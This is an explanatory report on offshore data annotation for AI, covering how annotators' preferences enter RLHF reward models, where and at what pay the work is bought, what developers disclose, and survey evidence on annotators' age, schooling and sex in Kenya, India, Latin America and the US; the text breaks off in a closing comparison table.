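# Does Offshore Annotation Broaden the Values That Shape AI, or Create a New Demographic Skew?

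## How annotators' judgments enter AI training

AI companies depend on data that people have sorted, corrected, written or rated by hand. The people paid to do this are called annotators, labelers or raters. AI companies in rich countries buy much of this work from lower-wage countries, including Kenya, the Philippines, India and Venezuela, a trade this report calls "offshore annotation". Some tasks only require workers to say what is in a picture. In others, workers decide whether a chatbot's answer is offensive or which of two replies to a moral question is better, and their own outlook can influence the product. Offshore annotation therefore raises a question about representation as well as the more familiar one about labour conditions. It may broaden the set of people whose values shape AI, or it may replace one narrow group with another.

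### Drawing boxes and judging harm

Self-driving car software needs millions of labelled examples before it can recognise a street. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) describes annotators going through hours of video frame by frame to mark vehicles, pedestrians, trees and trash cans. When car makers entered the annotation market in 2017, they wanted at least 99% accuracy. *Development of AI*, a policy brief by International Labour Organization researchers Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), notes that labelling every region of one image can take a worker up to two hours. Mistakes in this work can kill someone, but annotators with opposing political views will still agree on where a truck ends.

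In one afternoon, a worker may do some tasks that are value-laden, meaning the right answer depends partly on moral, political or cultural judgment, and others that are not. MIT Technology Review followed Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan engineer living in Colombia who takes tasks from Appen, a company that sells labelled data. Her tasks included sorting products into jewelry, clothing or bags, and a test for better-paid work with yes-or-no questions about whether social media videos contained "any crime or human rights violations". The test was value-laden because whether a video of a street protest shows a crime, for example, depends on whose law the viewer has in mind.

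Language models have created much more of this work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators scored each output's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. OpenAI had at first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how somebody would use the text. Annotators also compared outputs and wrote example answers from scratch. Writing answers leaves the most room for annotators' own judgment, because someone answering a question about, say, leaving a marriage has to decide what good advice contains. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that some of the tasks rest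 on value judgments, which the contractors' beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories may affect.

The line between the two kinds of task is not always clear. In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that annotation is fundamentally social categorisation, in which people and things are sorted into the categories a particular society uses. That seems right for labels such as "hateful" but rather strained for lane markings.

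### From a choice to a score

Annotators' opinions shape a chatbot's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rated higher. Lambert's (2025) textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the InstructGPT procedure as canonical.

The process starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Annotators write example answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them; OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this. The resulting chatbot then produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator chooses the better one. OpenAI had its annotators rank between four and nine answers and broke each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores an answer to a prompt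 with a single number. In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much from how it behaved before this step.

OpenAI ran that last step on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so the reward model used what it had learned from the annotators' choices to score answers that none of them had seen.

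A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the choices to the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for answers A and B. The formula depends only on the difference between them. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen, and A's chance approaches 100% as its score rises further above B's. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

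Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she should take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. Answer A tells her to decide for herself, and answer B tells her to give her parents' wishes great weight. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose A, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores A about 1 point higher than B, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. The last step of training then pushes the chatbot toward A. If 73 out of 100 choose B instead, the best-fitting difference is about −1, and training pushes the chatbot toward B. If the two pools are mixed in equal parts, the choices split evenly and the reward model scores both answers the same, even though each pool clearly favors one answer.

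The formula has no term for who made the choice. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that this kind of reward learning can behave like a hidden social welfare function, the economists' term for a rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking for everybody. The rule comes with the statistical method, so it may be adopted without anyone debating it. OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each to save money, which made disagreement hard to see. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average annotator's preference was always the right target. They suggested that for text that mainly affects a minority group, a developer might want to give more weight to annotators from that group.

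RLHF is only one part of how developers now turn a base model into an assistant, and other AI models supply many of the ratings that once came from people. The process described in this section is roughly how developers use the human preferences they do buy.

### How the work is bought, and where

A developer usually buys annotation data from a vendor. Lambert, who has bought such data himself, says the two sides agree on long written instructions, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. A small contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000. The early weeks are used for calibration, and the buyer can expect to throw out more of the data from those weeks.

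Vendors come in two main forms. Outsourcing firms employ annotators, often in an office, and sell their work to developers. One such firm is Sama in Kenya. Rani and colleagues cite reporting by Time that OpenAI used Sama workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to help remove toxic material from ChatGPT. Annotation platforms are websites that give tasks to workers, whom they treat as independent contractors and usually pay by the task. One platform, Appen, has claimed more than a million workers in about 170 countries. Scale AI, a San Francisco company, opened another, Remotasks, in 2017 to build a pool of cheap contractors. On Remotasks, one worker typically labels and another reviews, and pay depends on speed and accuracy.

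Rani and colleagues found that only a very small proportion of outsourcing firms' workers in India and Kenya had salaried posts with formal contracts. The rest worked on temporary contracts or for pay by the day, hour or task, so the office job can be less secure than it looks on paper. According to Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024), prominent Silicon Valley developers often subcontract labelling to companies that subcontract it again, and the developer may have little idea who made a given judgment.

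Low wages explain much of where annotation is done. In surveys from 2022, Rani and colleagues found average earnings of $1.10 an hour in Kenya, both in outsourcing firms and on platforms. In India the average was $2.20 in the firms and $3.70 on platforms, although half of the Indian platform workers earned $1.70 or less. Many countries have low wages, though, and MIT Technology Review reports that Scale went first to the Philippines and Kenya because both also had a history of outsourcing and people who spoke excellent English. Pixel Envy's *Behind the ‘A.I.’ Boom, an Army of Workers in ‘Digital Sweatshops’* quotes a Washington Post report in which former employees said that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on Remotasks. The Columbia Journalism Review's summary of the same investigation adds that the pay was often below the minimum wage. India also already had an outsourcing industry. Just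 Tech's *AI Labor in Asia Struggles and Strategy* describes India and the Philippines as central to data work, with firms there employing millions of people on tasks from content moderation to annotation.

Venezuela attracted annotation platforms because it had many educated people with internet connections whose salaries hyperinflation had wiped out, just as car makers' demand for labelled video was growing rapidly. The platforms did not go there for English speakers, and Fuentes runs many of her instructions through Google Translate. By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up about 75% of their workforces. Scale AI followed in 2019. Florian Alexander Schmidt, a German professor who studies the industry, told MIT Technology Review that the phenomenon takes "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure", and he thought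 it quite likely that another country in crisis would eventually fill the same role.

Vendors also leave these countries. Kenyan annotators told AFP (2025) that Remotasks suddenly cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Its parent company acknowledged a smaller presence in Kenya but said it had closed accounts for breaches of its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. The make-up of the workforce can therefore change in a month for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions. Annotation work came to these countries because of price, English, existing firms and economic collapse, so any wider range of moral outlooks that developers gained was a by-product.

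### Two claims about whose values count

A common objection to letting an AI company's own staff decide a model's values is that they are a narrow group. Smart and colleagues similarly write that a limited number of people in large technology companies and leading institutions often determine which labels count as correct. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of their annotators, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and also to their own, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases. Adding the judgments of thousands of people in Nairobi and Manila therefore looks like an improvement, even if the broader range of values is a by-product.

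González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the philosophical reasons for thinking so. A person's position in society affects what that person notices, and the blind spots in one view often become visible only beside another. Their example comes from the study of primates, where researchers explained social hierarchies mainly through the males until more women entered the field and saw what the females were doing. They also make a point that is easy to miss, which is that no single annotator has to be balanced. Balance can come from many people who each hold a definite view. (A stronger relative of this argument credits marginalised people with seeing things that comfortable people overlook.)

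Their case, though, is for a varied group of annotators in a well-organised process. It extends to offshore annotation as it exists only if the workers differ from the company's staff on matters that come up in the tasks, and the process allows those differences to affect training.

The rival claim is that neither happens reliably. Annotation work goes to people who have a computer and an internet connection, can often read English, and will accept the pay. Rani and colleagues found that workers were on average between 27 and 32 years old and often had a degree. Around half of the workers in India and Kenya had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. On many of the questions a chatbot gets, a 28-year-old engineering graduate in Bangalore may have more in common with a 28-year-old engineer in San Francisco than with a 60-year-old farmer in her own state.

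Smart and colleagues argue that buyers' instructions impose Western social categories on annotators elsewhere, who can seldom question them. Psychologists use WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich, Democratic) to describe the societies that supplied too many of their experimental subjects. Smart and colleagues ask whether annotation has an "inverse WEIRD" problem, in which people outside those societies judge material from within them. Workers who can lose their accounts overnight also have a reason to give the answer they think the client wants.

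These two reasons for doubt conflict more than their supporters tend to notice. If instructions and fear keep annotators' own views out of their judgments, it makes little difference whether the pool is skewed or varied. The make-up of the pool matters only to the extent that some of those views still affect the annotations.

Part of the disagreement is over what "diversify" means. It can mean adding viewpoints that were absent before, which is the sense that González Barman and colleagues' argument mostly requires. It can also mean bringing the pool of annotators closer to a reference population, such as the world's adults. Suppose a developer has a hundred annotators in Ohio and hires a hundred Kenyan graduates in their twenties. If some of the Kenyans hold views that nobody in the Ohio group held, the pool has become more diverse in the first sense. In the second sense, it has become more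 representative of the world's adults by nationality but may well have become less so by age and schooling.

The first sense is easier to satisfy, but under the Bradley–Terry formula it may not be enough. If ten annotators in a hundred choose answer B over answer A, the data include their view, but the reward model still learns to score A about 2.2 points higher. Adding a missing viewpoint can help a developer who examines why annotators disagree. Fitting the formula alone reproduces the majority's ranking, so the share of annotators who hold each view matters.

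Whether an offshore pool broadens the values that shape AI also depends on whom it is compared with. The hopeful claim that it does rests on a comparison with company staff. Annotators in rich countries are a more practical comparison, since a developer that stopped buying judgments in Nairobi could buy them in Ohio. The public is the most demanding comparison and the least definite, because it might mean one country's adults, all the world's adults, or the people who use the model. Even a model's early users can be an unrepresentative group. Ouyang and colleagues report that, for most of their project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks. Annotators who matched those users would have had the same skew.

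## Identify which value judgments are still made offshore

The first thing to find out about an offshore workforce is what its workers decide, because some tasks, such as drawing boxes around trucks, involve hardly any value judgments. Headcounts are a poor guide to this. If a supplier in Nairobi employs 950 people to label street scenes and 50 to choose between chatbot answers, the ages and opinions of the 50 matter far more, but figures for the whole firm would mostly reflect the other 950.

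It also matters what the developer does with the labels. In the best-known Kenyan case, OpenAI's contract with Sama, Time reported that workers read passages of text and labelled those that described such things as sexual abuse, violence or hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for toxic text, so the workers' judgments affected what the system would block rather than which of two acceptable answers a chatbot should give. Some of this labelling needed little cultural judgment, since people nearly everywhere would recognise a description of child abuse. Hate speech is harder, because an annotator has to decide when an insult to a religion, say, becomes hatred of its followers. The contract ended in 2022, so it does not show which judgments Kenyan workers make now.

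In 2023 and 2024, Dias found Brazilians fact-checking posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen, at 40 posts an hour (*Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, 2026). Many of the posts were about politics or the floods that had devastated parts of Brazil. The work involved value judgments, because whether a political post is misleading depends partly on the facts and partly on what the reader thinks it implies. Dias learned of the work only by contacting workers directly. Platforms often give projects nicknames, leave out the client's name and make workers sign non-disclosure agreements. Annotators therefore usually know the task but not its purpose, which developers seldom publish.

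### What developers disclose

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) read the public documentation of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) to answer ten questions about each, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators. Chalkidis graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (an account that would meet open-science standards). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published good accounts of their early models, but all three published much less, or nothing, about later ones.

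*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results. It is the latest edition of a regular scoring of AI companies by researchers at Stanford and other universities, and it covers 13 companies and 100 indicators. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquires data, and three of those concern data that people make for it: the main sources, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The average company met 31% of the twelve, and OpenAI met one (8%).

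| Developer | Fullest account of its annotators | What it disclosed for its 2025 model | Data-acquisition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2022: about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, with their countries, ages and schooling | Nothing about annotators | 8% |
| Anthropic | 2022: US-based workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, others from Upwork | Uses several data-work platforms, which it does not name | 25% |
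| Meta | 2023: the tests that applicants had to pass, but not their number or location | Human-made data "from our vendors" | 33% |
| Google | 2023: human raters compared answers; no number or location | Nothing about annotators | 33% |
| Alibaba | 2024: annotators ranked answers; nothing on hiring | Nothing about annotators | 17% |

The first three columns draw on Chalkidis and the last on Wan and colleagues.

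Readers should be cautious about a high score on the index. In the 2024 edition, several companies expanded their disclosures about human labour by clarifying that they used none. The three indicators also leave out age, education, religion and politics, so a company could satisfy all of them while revealing only the location of its annotators and nothing else about their backgrounds. The overall average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers also introduced 55 new indicators and made some old ones stricter, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive.

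Anthropic discloses a little more than its competitors. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the system card that Anthropic published with Claude 4 in May 2025, which lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the training material. Chalkidis found that Anthropic says the platforms' work includes selecting preferred outputs, the kind of judgment that trains a reward model. Neither document gives a country. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, an unchecked machine-written summary, says that Anthropic's contracts require platforms to pay workers fairly wherever they live. If that is right, Anthropic was still buying from such platforms, but the rule does not show what it bought.

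Chalkidis offers three explanations for why developers report less about human feedback: they now write mainly about reasoning and new capabilities, they may have changed their use of it too little to think it worth reporting, and they rely more on model-generated data. Offshore rating would be continuing much as before under the second explanation but would have declined under the third. Published documents are not enough to determine which is true.

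The EU's AI Act may force some disclosure, because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties for breaches due from August 2026. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* calls these summaries the best available chance to glimpse the data, despite significant shortcomings in the official template. A summary that only listed datasets would not show who made the ratings in them.

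### Finding the suppliers from outside

SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational corporations, tried to fill the gap in March 2026 with Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Silva searched media reports, trade union statements and companies' own publications, and found at least 30 firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each.

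Silva calls the list "likely incomplete", since it depends on information that is already public, and a business database lists almost 500 companies in the field. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic as buyers. Twenty of the 30 suppliers have their headquarters in the United States, but many recruit around the world, so headquarters are a poor guide to where the workers are. Most importantly for the question of values, SOMO mapped companies and not tasks, so the list doesn't show whether a supplier rates political answers or labels shelves in a warehouse.

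*Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, also from Tech Policy Press, argues that technology companies send context-dependent work, such as content moderation, to particular large subcontractors they regard as trustworthy. Value-laden tasks may therefore be more concentrated than a list of 30 names suggests.

Workers can also supply evidence that companies withhold. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) combined questionnaires with records that workers obtained through their legal rights to data about themselves. This approach is slower than searching the press, but the workers know what they labelled, so it is better for identifying which work involved value judgments.

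### Contracts that ended

The list of suppliers also goes out of date quickly. When Remotasks cut off its Kenyan workers in March 2024, during a wider withdrawal from several countries, either someone else took over the decisions they had been making or nobody did. In the same year Google ended its contract with Appen, whose workers had been training the model now called Gemini. Google told the Guardian that the work would go to "new suppliers", so a contract can end without the work ending. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, the parent of Remotasks, and Google quickly said it would stop using the company, reportedly to keep its plans from a competitor.

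The most recent large change was in Nairobi, where Sama announced on 16 April 2026 that it was making more than 1,000 workers redundant after Meta gave notice that it was ending its engagement. Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed one of them under the name Grace. She said managers had blamed a Swedish newspaper's February investigation, which described how Meta's camera glasses captured intimate footage. She also said Meta emptied the workers' task queues on the night it appeared. Neither Meta nor Sama responded to Arends before publication, so this explanation rests on the workers' account.

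Sama lost at least a quarter of its East African jobs at once, if its workforce there was still about the 2,000 to 4,000 that Brailsford gave in a student report, *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*. It is much less clear how many value judgments went with those jobs, because the number of redundancies doesn't show what the work involved. Arends describes the workers as trainers for Meta's AI systems, including the glasses. Someone who labels what the glasses see may spend a night identifying kitchens and furniture, or may have to decide which scenes are too private to keep.

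Some outsourced work was never offshore. Silva reports that GlobalLogic contractors were improving Gemini in the United States, and that workers in Dublin were doing AI training for Meta through Covalen. In a report on data workers in the US, the American communications workers' union, the CWA, disputes the picture of badly paid foreigners and comfortable Americans. Evidence that work was outsourced is therefore only weak evidence that it was done offshore.

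### What has taken over from human ratings

The substitutes for offshore annotators differ in how much of the old influence they remove.

Automatic checking removes raters' value judgments completely, but mostly from tasks that involved few of them. Developers now train models extensively on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can verify the answer. This reduces the share of training that depends on human ratings. Those ratings may still matter as much as before on questions about abortion or family duty, because no program can check the answers. The overall share of human data would therefore exaggerate how far value judgments have moved away from people.

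AI models do rate answers on such topics. The developer gives one model written objectives and has it produce or select answers that fit them. The model being trained then learns to prefer these to answers produced without the objectives. According to Chalkidis, Meta and Alibaba acknowledge that models now generate most of their training data.

An AI rater may still reflect annotators' judgments, depending on how it was trained. If it is instructed to prefer the less offensive answer, it still has to judge what counts as offensive. That judgment comes from its pretraining text and, if it has been post-trained, from earlier human ratings. The more precise the instruction, the less the rating depends on these sources.

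Old ratings can affect later models, even at other companies. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and added public datasets, including roughly 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic had bought from American workers. Those workers' judgments thus helped train Meta's reward models, and they may have had some effect on later models, since Meta used its increasingly strong models to build larger datasets for Llama 3. Offshore judgments can persist in the same way after a supplier has closed, although nobody outside the developer can say how much of their influence remains.

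An AI rater can also exaggerate the majority view it has learned. In the earlier example, 73 out of 100 annotators preferred answer A, so the reward model scored A about 1 point higher than B. If that model then labels 100 similar comparisons by picking the higher-scoring answer each time, it picks A in all 100. These labels omit the disagreement of the other 27 annotators, so training a second reward model on them will push the score difference well past 1 point. The developer can avoid this by training the second model on the first model's probability, 73% for A, instead of its pick.

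Annotators sometimes consult an AI without the developer's knowledge. Dias found that some of the Brazilians checking posts for Meta, short of time and guidance, asked ChatGPT how to classify them. Judgments about Brazilian politics that were credited to Brazilians may therefore have come from an American company's chatbot and reflected what its own annotators had taught it.

Written rules move influence from annotators to the people who write the rules. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, while other developers use terms such as "model specification". Under Claude's constitution, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the model should consider non-Western perspectives. Anthropic described the advantage as making values explicit, rather than leaving them "determined implicitly" through human feedback. But Chalkidis concludes that the developer's own team most likely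 chose the objectives in all six model families studied, which returns influence to the narrow group that offshore annotation might have balanced.

The exchange has some merit, because outsiders can read and criticise a published rule. In Wan and colleagues' index, the average company met 67% of the indicators on its policy for model behaviour and 31% of those on data acquisition. OpenAI met 75% and 8%. Outsiders therefore know much more about the rules than about the annotators who apply them. Annotators still have some influence wherever a rule is vague. For example, an annotator judging a joke about arranged marriage would have to decide what "respect other cultures" means.

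Specialist graders are the remaining substitute. Wan and colleagues name Turing and Mercor among the companies entering the market for human-made data. AI for Social Impact's newsletter, *Deep Dive*, says that US intermediaries recruit doctors, lawyers, scientists and people with doctorates for the big technology companies. This evidence is thin and does not show how many ratings these specialists supply. Where specialists take over a task, their influence replaces that of offshore workers, and they are another small and highly educated group. This hardly matters for the dose of a drug, but it matters more for how bluntly to tell a patient that she is dying, because a medical degree does not settle that question and customs differ on whether her family should hear first.

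### What to ask

The answers to a few questions would settle most of this for a given workforce. The first question is best asked of the supplier, and the others of the developer.

- How many hours did workers in each country spend last year on each kind of task? Without an answer, a workforce of thousands may be setting values every day or hardly at all.
- Did their labels go into a filter, a reward model, example answers or only a test of the finished model? If the developer will not say, there is no way to tell how a skew among the workers could reach users.
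- What share of the ratings on moral, political and cultural prompts came from these workers, and what share from other people or from AI? A share of all ratings is not enough, since most of them may concern code.
- If an AI model did the rating, whose judgments trained that model, and in which countries were those people? A developer that answers only "we use AI feedback" may still be relying on a pool of annotators that it stopped paying years ago.
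- Who wrote the rules, and who decided the cases that the rules did not cover? If this stays secret, an outsider may credit workers in Nairobi or Manila with choices that somebody in San Francisco made.

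## Find out who the annotators are

Once it is clear which value judgments a workforce makes, the next step is to find out who makes them. Assessing the pool requires figures on annotators' age, sex, schooling, language and whether they live in a city or the countryside, as well as their countries. It also requires the number of people behind each figure, which is usually small.

### OpenAI's two surveys

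OpenAI published figures of this kind for two early projects. In 2020, it trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and 21 of the annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. For InstructGPT, in 2022, 19 of about 40 annotators answered a survey.

Of the 19 InstructGPT respondents, 14 were under 35 and none were 65 or older. Seventeen had a degree, including seven with a master's. There were almost equal numbers of men and women. The published percentages for nationality fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe.

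The 2020 group was much more American than the 2022 group (45% against 17%). Of the 20 people who gave a nationality in 2020, nine were American and six were Filipino, with one each from Britain, India, Serbia, South Africa and Turkey. Seven of the 21 people in the 2020 group were 40 or older, compared with at most five of the 19 in 2022. The share with a degree was almost the same, at 86% (18 of 21) in 2020 and 89% in 2022.

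A sceptic of offshore annotation would predict that pattern, though samples this small can only suggest it. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and more than half of the InstructGPT annotators have no recorded nationality. If all of them were American, the true American share was above 60%, and if none were, it was about 8%. The education figure is a little more reliable, because the 17 graduates who answered would make up more than 40% of the workforce even if nobody else had a degree.

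The categories in a survey can also mislead. Ten of the 19 called themselves Southeast Asian, although only four were Filipino and nobody gave another Southeast Asian nationality. OpenAI's list of ethnicities had no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshis and the Indian probably chose the closest one. OpenAI describes its annotators as mostly American or Southeast Asian, but only seven of the 18 who gave a nationality fit that description.

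Both surveys are out of date, and neither covered religion, politics, income or place of residence. None of the five companies that Chalkidis studied published a comparable table with its 2025 model.

### Kenya and India

*Life After Meta* (WageIndicator, 2026) has the most recent Kenyan figures. WageIndicator, a foundation that collects pay data worldwide, ran the survey with Kenya's Data Labelers Association, a workers' group with 1,100 members. Fifty-seven people completed it. Their average age was about 27, men and women answered in similar numbers, and most had a bachelor's degree. In the month before the survey, the women earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main platform or employer and the men 26,107, or roughly $200. These averages aren't adjusted for hours worked, and some of the men worked 229 paid hours that month.

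After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum wage covers their work. Only two in ten men and none of the women reached the foundation's "Living Tariff", its estimate of what self-employed workers need to cover their living costs plus expenses such as internet access and electricity. These annotators are therefore middle class by schooling but not by income, and a profile that reports only one would be misleading.

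The 57 respondents were not a random sample. They volunteered through a workers' association during Sama's mass redundancies, so organised and worried workers are probably over-represented. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a figure near 50%. On age and schooling, at least, the answers agree with the 2022 surveys by Rani and colleagues, who do not report how many people took part.

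The annotators' education is much more unusual for Kenya than their age. In the 2019 census, about three-quarters of Kenyans were under 35, as were a little more than half of adults. A workforce with an average age of 27 is somewhat younger than the adult population. But only around 3.5% of people had reached university, so a workforce in which most people have a bachelor's degree comes from a small part of the population.

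Not everyone who labels data in Nairobi is Kenyan, either, so you can't reliably infer even workers' nationality from a supplier's address. After Meta's contract with Sama ended, the association met many workers who were planning to return to their home countries.

The technical education common among India's annotators is rare in the country as a whole. In India's last completed census, in 2011, about 8% of people aged 15 and over had a degree of any kind. That share has certainly risen since, but not nearly enough to make these workers typical.

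In India, women on annotation platforms earned an average of $4.30 an hour and men $2.10, while women and men at outsourcing firms earned nearly the same. Rani and colleagues attribute the gap between platforms and firms to the different tasks each offers, and different tasks may well explain the pay gap between women and men too. If so, the overall share of women in an Indian workforce would be a poor guide to their share among those rating chatbot answers.

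### Latin America and the Philippines

*Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Williams, De Los Santos et al., 2025) surveyed 100 people from 16 countries who worked on Toloka, an annotation platform. Thirty-six percent lived in Venezuela and 24% in Brazil. Half were women, and most were single. Forty percent were between 25 and 35, 28% were younger, and the oldest was 60. Thirty-one percent had a bachelor's degree, 13% a two-year college degree and 25% technical training.

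All 100 respondents worked from their own computers and were proficient in English. Williams and colleagues take both facts as signs of a middle-class background, since some public schools in the region teach no foreign language. They also point to homes built of concrete brick, but this is weaker evidence because many poor neighbourhoods in Latin American cities are built almost entirely of it. The English result also needs some caution, because the researchers offered the questionnaire in Spanish and English but not in Portuguese, so a Brazilian who read neither language could hardly have taken part. They acknowledge that 100 people do not represent the region's workers. Only about a third of the sample's work was data labelling, and the rest was mainly testing products, answering surveys and translating.

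Women made up 68.8% of the respondents in Mushro's *From Double to Triple Burden* (2025), a survey of 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. No whole number of people out of 30 gives that percentage, and the only fit for a smaller group is 11 out of 16, so nearly half the sample probably skipped the question. About 71% had two or more jobs, and half said they were paid for their work only sometimes or infrequently. Mushro, who is affiliated with the annotation company Sapien AI, acknowledges that the sample favours people with reliable internet and electricity.

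How she recruited people seems to have affected the result. Almost everyone who came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an annotation platform, or the survey company Qualtrics was a man, so most of the women must have come through annotators' groups on messaging services such as WhatsApp. Recruiting only through the companies or only through the groups would have produced a very different sample. The even split on Toloka may be no more representative, and it is hard to say whether women are over-represented among the region's annotators.

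Comparing annotators with national figures is especially difficult for Venezuela. Its last census was in 2011, before more than seven million people left, and many annotators are among them. One is Fuentes, the Venezuelan engineer working from Colombia. A developer would have to decide whether to count her judgments as Venezuelan or Colombian, and they may be a bit of both.

Evidence is thinnest for the Philippines, although it is one of the main suppliers of annotation. OpenAI's two surveys included about ten Filipinos between them, and OpenAI did not break down age or schooling by country. Anyone who describes Filipino annotators as young graduates is extrapolating from elsewhere, though the guess is reasonable because the work is so similar.

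None of these surveys reports how many annotators live in the countryside. Annotators probably skew urban, because office workers must live within reach of the office, which for Sama means Nairobi, and online workers need a steady internet connection.

### How the work selects people

English is probably the strictest filter. In India's 2011 census, only about one person in ten reported speaking it, even as a second or third language. A job with instructions in English therefore excludes most of the country, and those who remain are disproportionately urban and well educated. Some workers, such as Fuentes, get around this with machine translation. Clients also favor some varieties of other languages over others. According to Mushro, they strongly prefer European Spanish to Latin American dialects, and audio recorded in Spain can pay more than three times as much.

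A platform worker needs a computer, electricity, an internet connection and some way of receiving money from abroad. An outsourcing firm provides most of this, so it can hire people who own no computer if they can get to its office. Firms and platforms in the same city may therefore recruit from different social classes, though Rani and colleagues found that workers in both were similar in age and education.

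These filters mostly select the same people, so removing one would make fewer new people eligible than if the filters were unrelated. Suppose that 20% of a country's adults read English well, 20% have a computer with a steady connection, and 15% have both. Giving away laptops would raise the eligible share from 15% to 20%, and the newcomers would still be people who learned good English at school. If the two were unrelated, only 4% of adults would have both, and free laptops would multiply the eligible group by five.

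Employers ask for degrees, but Rani and colleagues attribute the number of graduates among annotators mostly to a shortage of better jobs. One Indian annotator of medical scans told them that she relied on the biology she had learned in her tenth year of school. They add that many outsourcing firms attract applicants by promising that they will become data scientists. If they are right, dropping a degree requirement would change little as long as graduates lack better jobs.

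Low pay helps explain why the workforce is young. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association and a former annotator, told WageIndicator that younger people are usually comfortable with low pay because they do not know what they should be earning. People with children to support have more reason to leave, or never to start. But work from home attracts people who cannot take an office job, including, Mushro argues, women who care for relatives.

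Applicants also face entrance tests. Kinyua describes difficult cognitive tests, and OpenAI selected its InstructGPT annotators partly for agreement with its researchers. OpenAI also wanted a team that could recognise offensive speech about many groups, but said it could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria. Instead, it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. A confident graduate who has read about a minority group could give the same answer as a member of that group.

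Referrals may narrow a pool further, since people tend to recommend their friends and classmates. There is little direct evidence of how much annotation work spreads this way. Mushro's experience suggests referrals could matter, because switching from a platform to messaging groups brought many women into what had been a sample of men.

### American annotators have degrees too

If the same skew appears among annotators in rich countries, it is a feature of annotation in general and a poor argument against buying the work offshore. The best available comparison is a survey of 914 annotators in the United States, published in Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). Scale AI funded the study and helped prepare the questions. The consultancy Oxford Economics ran the survey in October 2025 by emailing a random selection of American workers on Outlier, Scale AI's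 platform. Scale AI has an interest in showing that annotators are contented professionals, but age and schooling are harder to misrepresent than satisfaction. The sample is large enough to keep the margin of error to about three points, setting aside any bias in who chose to answer.

Of these Americans, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42% of the American workforce. More than four in ten had a master's or a doctorate. The typical respondent was between 35 and 44, close to the median age of American workers, and 58% were women. About two-thirds identified as White, 14% as Asian, 13% as Black and 9% as Hispanic.

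| Workforce | Respondents | Age | Women | Bachelor's degree or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries, 2020 | 21 | 43% in their twenties | 62% | 86% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT, 2022 | 19 | 74% under 35 | 44% | 89% |
| India and Kenya, 2022 | Not reported | Average 27 to 32 | Not reported | "Often" |
| Latin America and Caribbean, Toloka | 100 | 68% aged 35 or under | 50% | 31% bachelor's; higher degrees not reported |
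| Kenya, 2026 | 57 | Average about 27 | About half | Most |
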